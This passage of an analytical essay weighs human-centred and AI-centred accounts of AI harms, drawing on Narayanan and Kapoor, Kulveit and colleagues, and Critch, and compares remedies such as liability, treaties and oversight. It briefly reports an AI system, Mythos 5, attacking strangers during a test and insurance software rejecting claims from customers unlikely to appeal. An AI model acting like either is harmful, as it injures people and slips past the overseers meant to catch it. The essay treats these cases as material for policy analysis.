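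Several critics object to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) finds AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose reply the guide discusses, bases his objection mainly on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better software cannot remove obstacles outside it, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near it. Leading labs have since given AI systems a growing share of their research, so this admission matters more now.

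The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor uses Narayanan's own forecast. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, describes an interview in which he foresees chief executives handing over most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. In such a company, "the chief executive decided" would still be true, and she would still be the person to sue. But if she accepts every recommendation because her rivals accept theirs, the sentence exaggerates her influence. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who has to approve every decision tends to become a rubber stamp.

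Narayanan and Kapoor count on market forces to keep people in control, because a company loses money when poorly controlled software makes mistakes. This is persuasive about mistakes that hurt the company, but much less so about software that works well. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can lose influence even while each system does exactly what its owner asked, so making the systems more reliable would not help and might encourage owners to hand more over to them. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about this except that such changes will be slow and that voters and regulators can respond. They may be right, but their habit of making people the subjects of their sentences can't show that they are.

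### The opposite mistake

Always restoring a human subject can make an account less accurate. For the software described earlier, which rejects claims from people who seem unlikely to appeal, a reporter who avoids making AI the subject of a sentence might write that "the insurer's managers targeted customers who would not fight back". This names the people who should answer for the harm, but it accuses them of a plan they never made. It also suggests that the problem is confined to one unscrupulous company. If the behaviour came from the way a vendor trained its model, the same thing may be happening to customers of many other insurers whose managers are decent.

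A better account needs two sentences: "The insurer installed the software and did not check which claims it was rejecting. The software had learned to reject claims from people unlikely to appeal." A court can hold the insurer liable for what the first sentence describes, and an engineer needs the second to find the fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the opposite mistake when they write that people face the risks of AI at deployment, not during development. Mythos 5 attacked strangers during a test, before any business had given it that kind of work. Their example of a robot that steals paperclips also depends on someone noticing the theft. The AI Security Institute noticed the July attack only because of unusual traffic.

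Companies have an interest in saying that nobody chose what their software did. Before accepting this claim, an investigator should read the instructions and the training criteria, and find out who saw the results and whether they then stopped the behaviour. If the claims director saw the pattern in March and kept the software running until December, she chose to let it continue for those nine months.

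### What each description asks people to do

The choice of subject affects which remedies come to mind, though a careful reader can think of others.

| What is left after naming the actors | Who has to act | Typical remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the firm or agency that made the decision | liability, duties to explain and consult, elections | proving who decided |
| Pressure among named actors | rivals acting together, or a regulator above them | common rules, treaties, taxes | those who stay out gain an advantage |
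| Behaviour that nobody chose | the developer and whoever installed the system | tests, limited access, retraining, withdrawal | finding the behaviour in time |

If the only concern is the claims director's decision, a law can require her to consult the clerks or tell customers that software will assess their claims. When insurers compete, a duty on one may send its customers to another, so the duty has to apply to every insurer. States can't pass a law that binds all their rivals, so they need agreements and a way to check that others comply.

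Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They also want statisticians to track what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the more companies gain by evading it. They are also wary of giving the task to the state, because a government that distributes the income from AI to citizens who no longer earn wages protects them from companies but gains great power over them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

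Critch says that different descriptions of the harm lead to different remedies. If many separate agents caused it, people should make sure each is strongly averse to pushing humanity aside. If competition caused it, people should reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find ways for rivals to cooperate. He considers both remedies necessary.

He also imagines a war that shows why putting a person back in charge may not be enough. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to destroy the other if it is attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a false alarm kills everyone. In the other, officers have to give the order, but they have public instructions to retaliate, and they believe the same false alarm. A treaty requiring a human decision would make a person the subject of the sentence, but here it would change only who starts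 the war. The two governments would also need better detectors, more time before they respond, and some reason to distrust each other less.

Remedies for one problem can also make another worse. If the main danger is behaviour that nobody chose, governments might keep the most capable models in a few closely watched companies, where someone can switch them off. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions because they worry more about what people will do with AI, and a few companies with sole control of it could do a great deal of harm. They prefer to spread capable models widely and strengthen the defences of hospitals, banks and computer networks. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a legislator who follows their advice needs to be fairly confident that the model will not do anything dangerous unasked.
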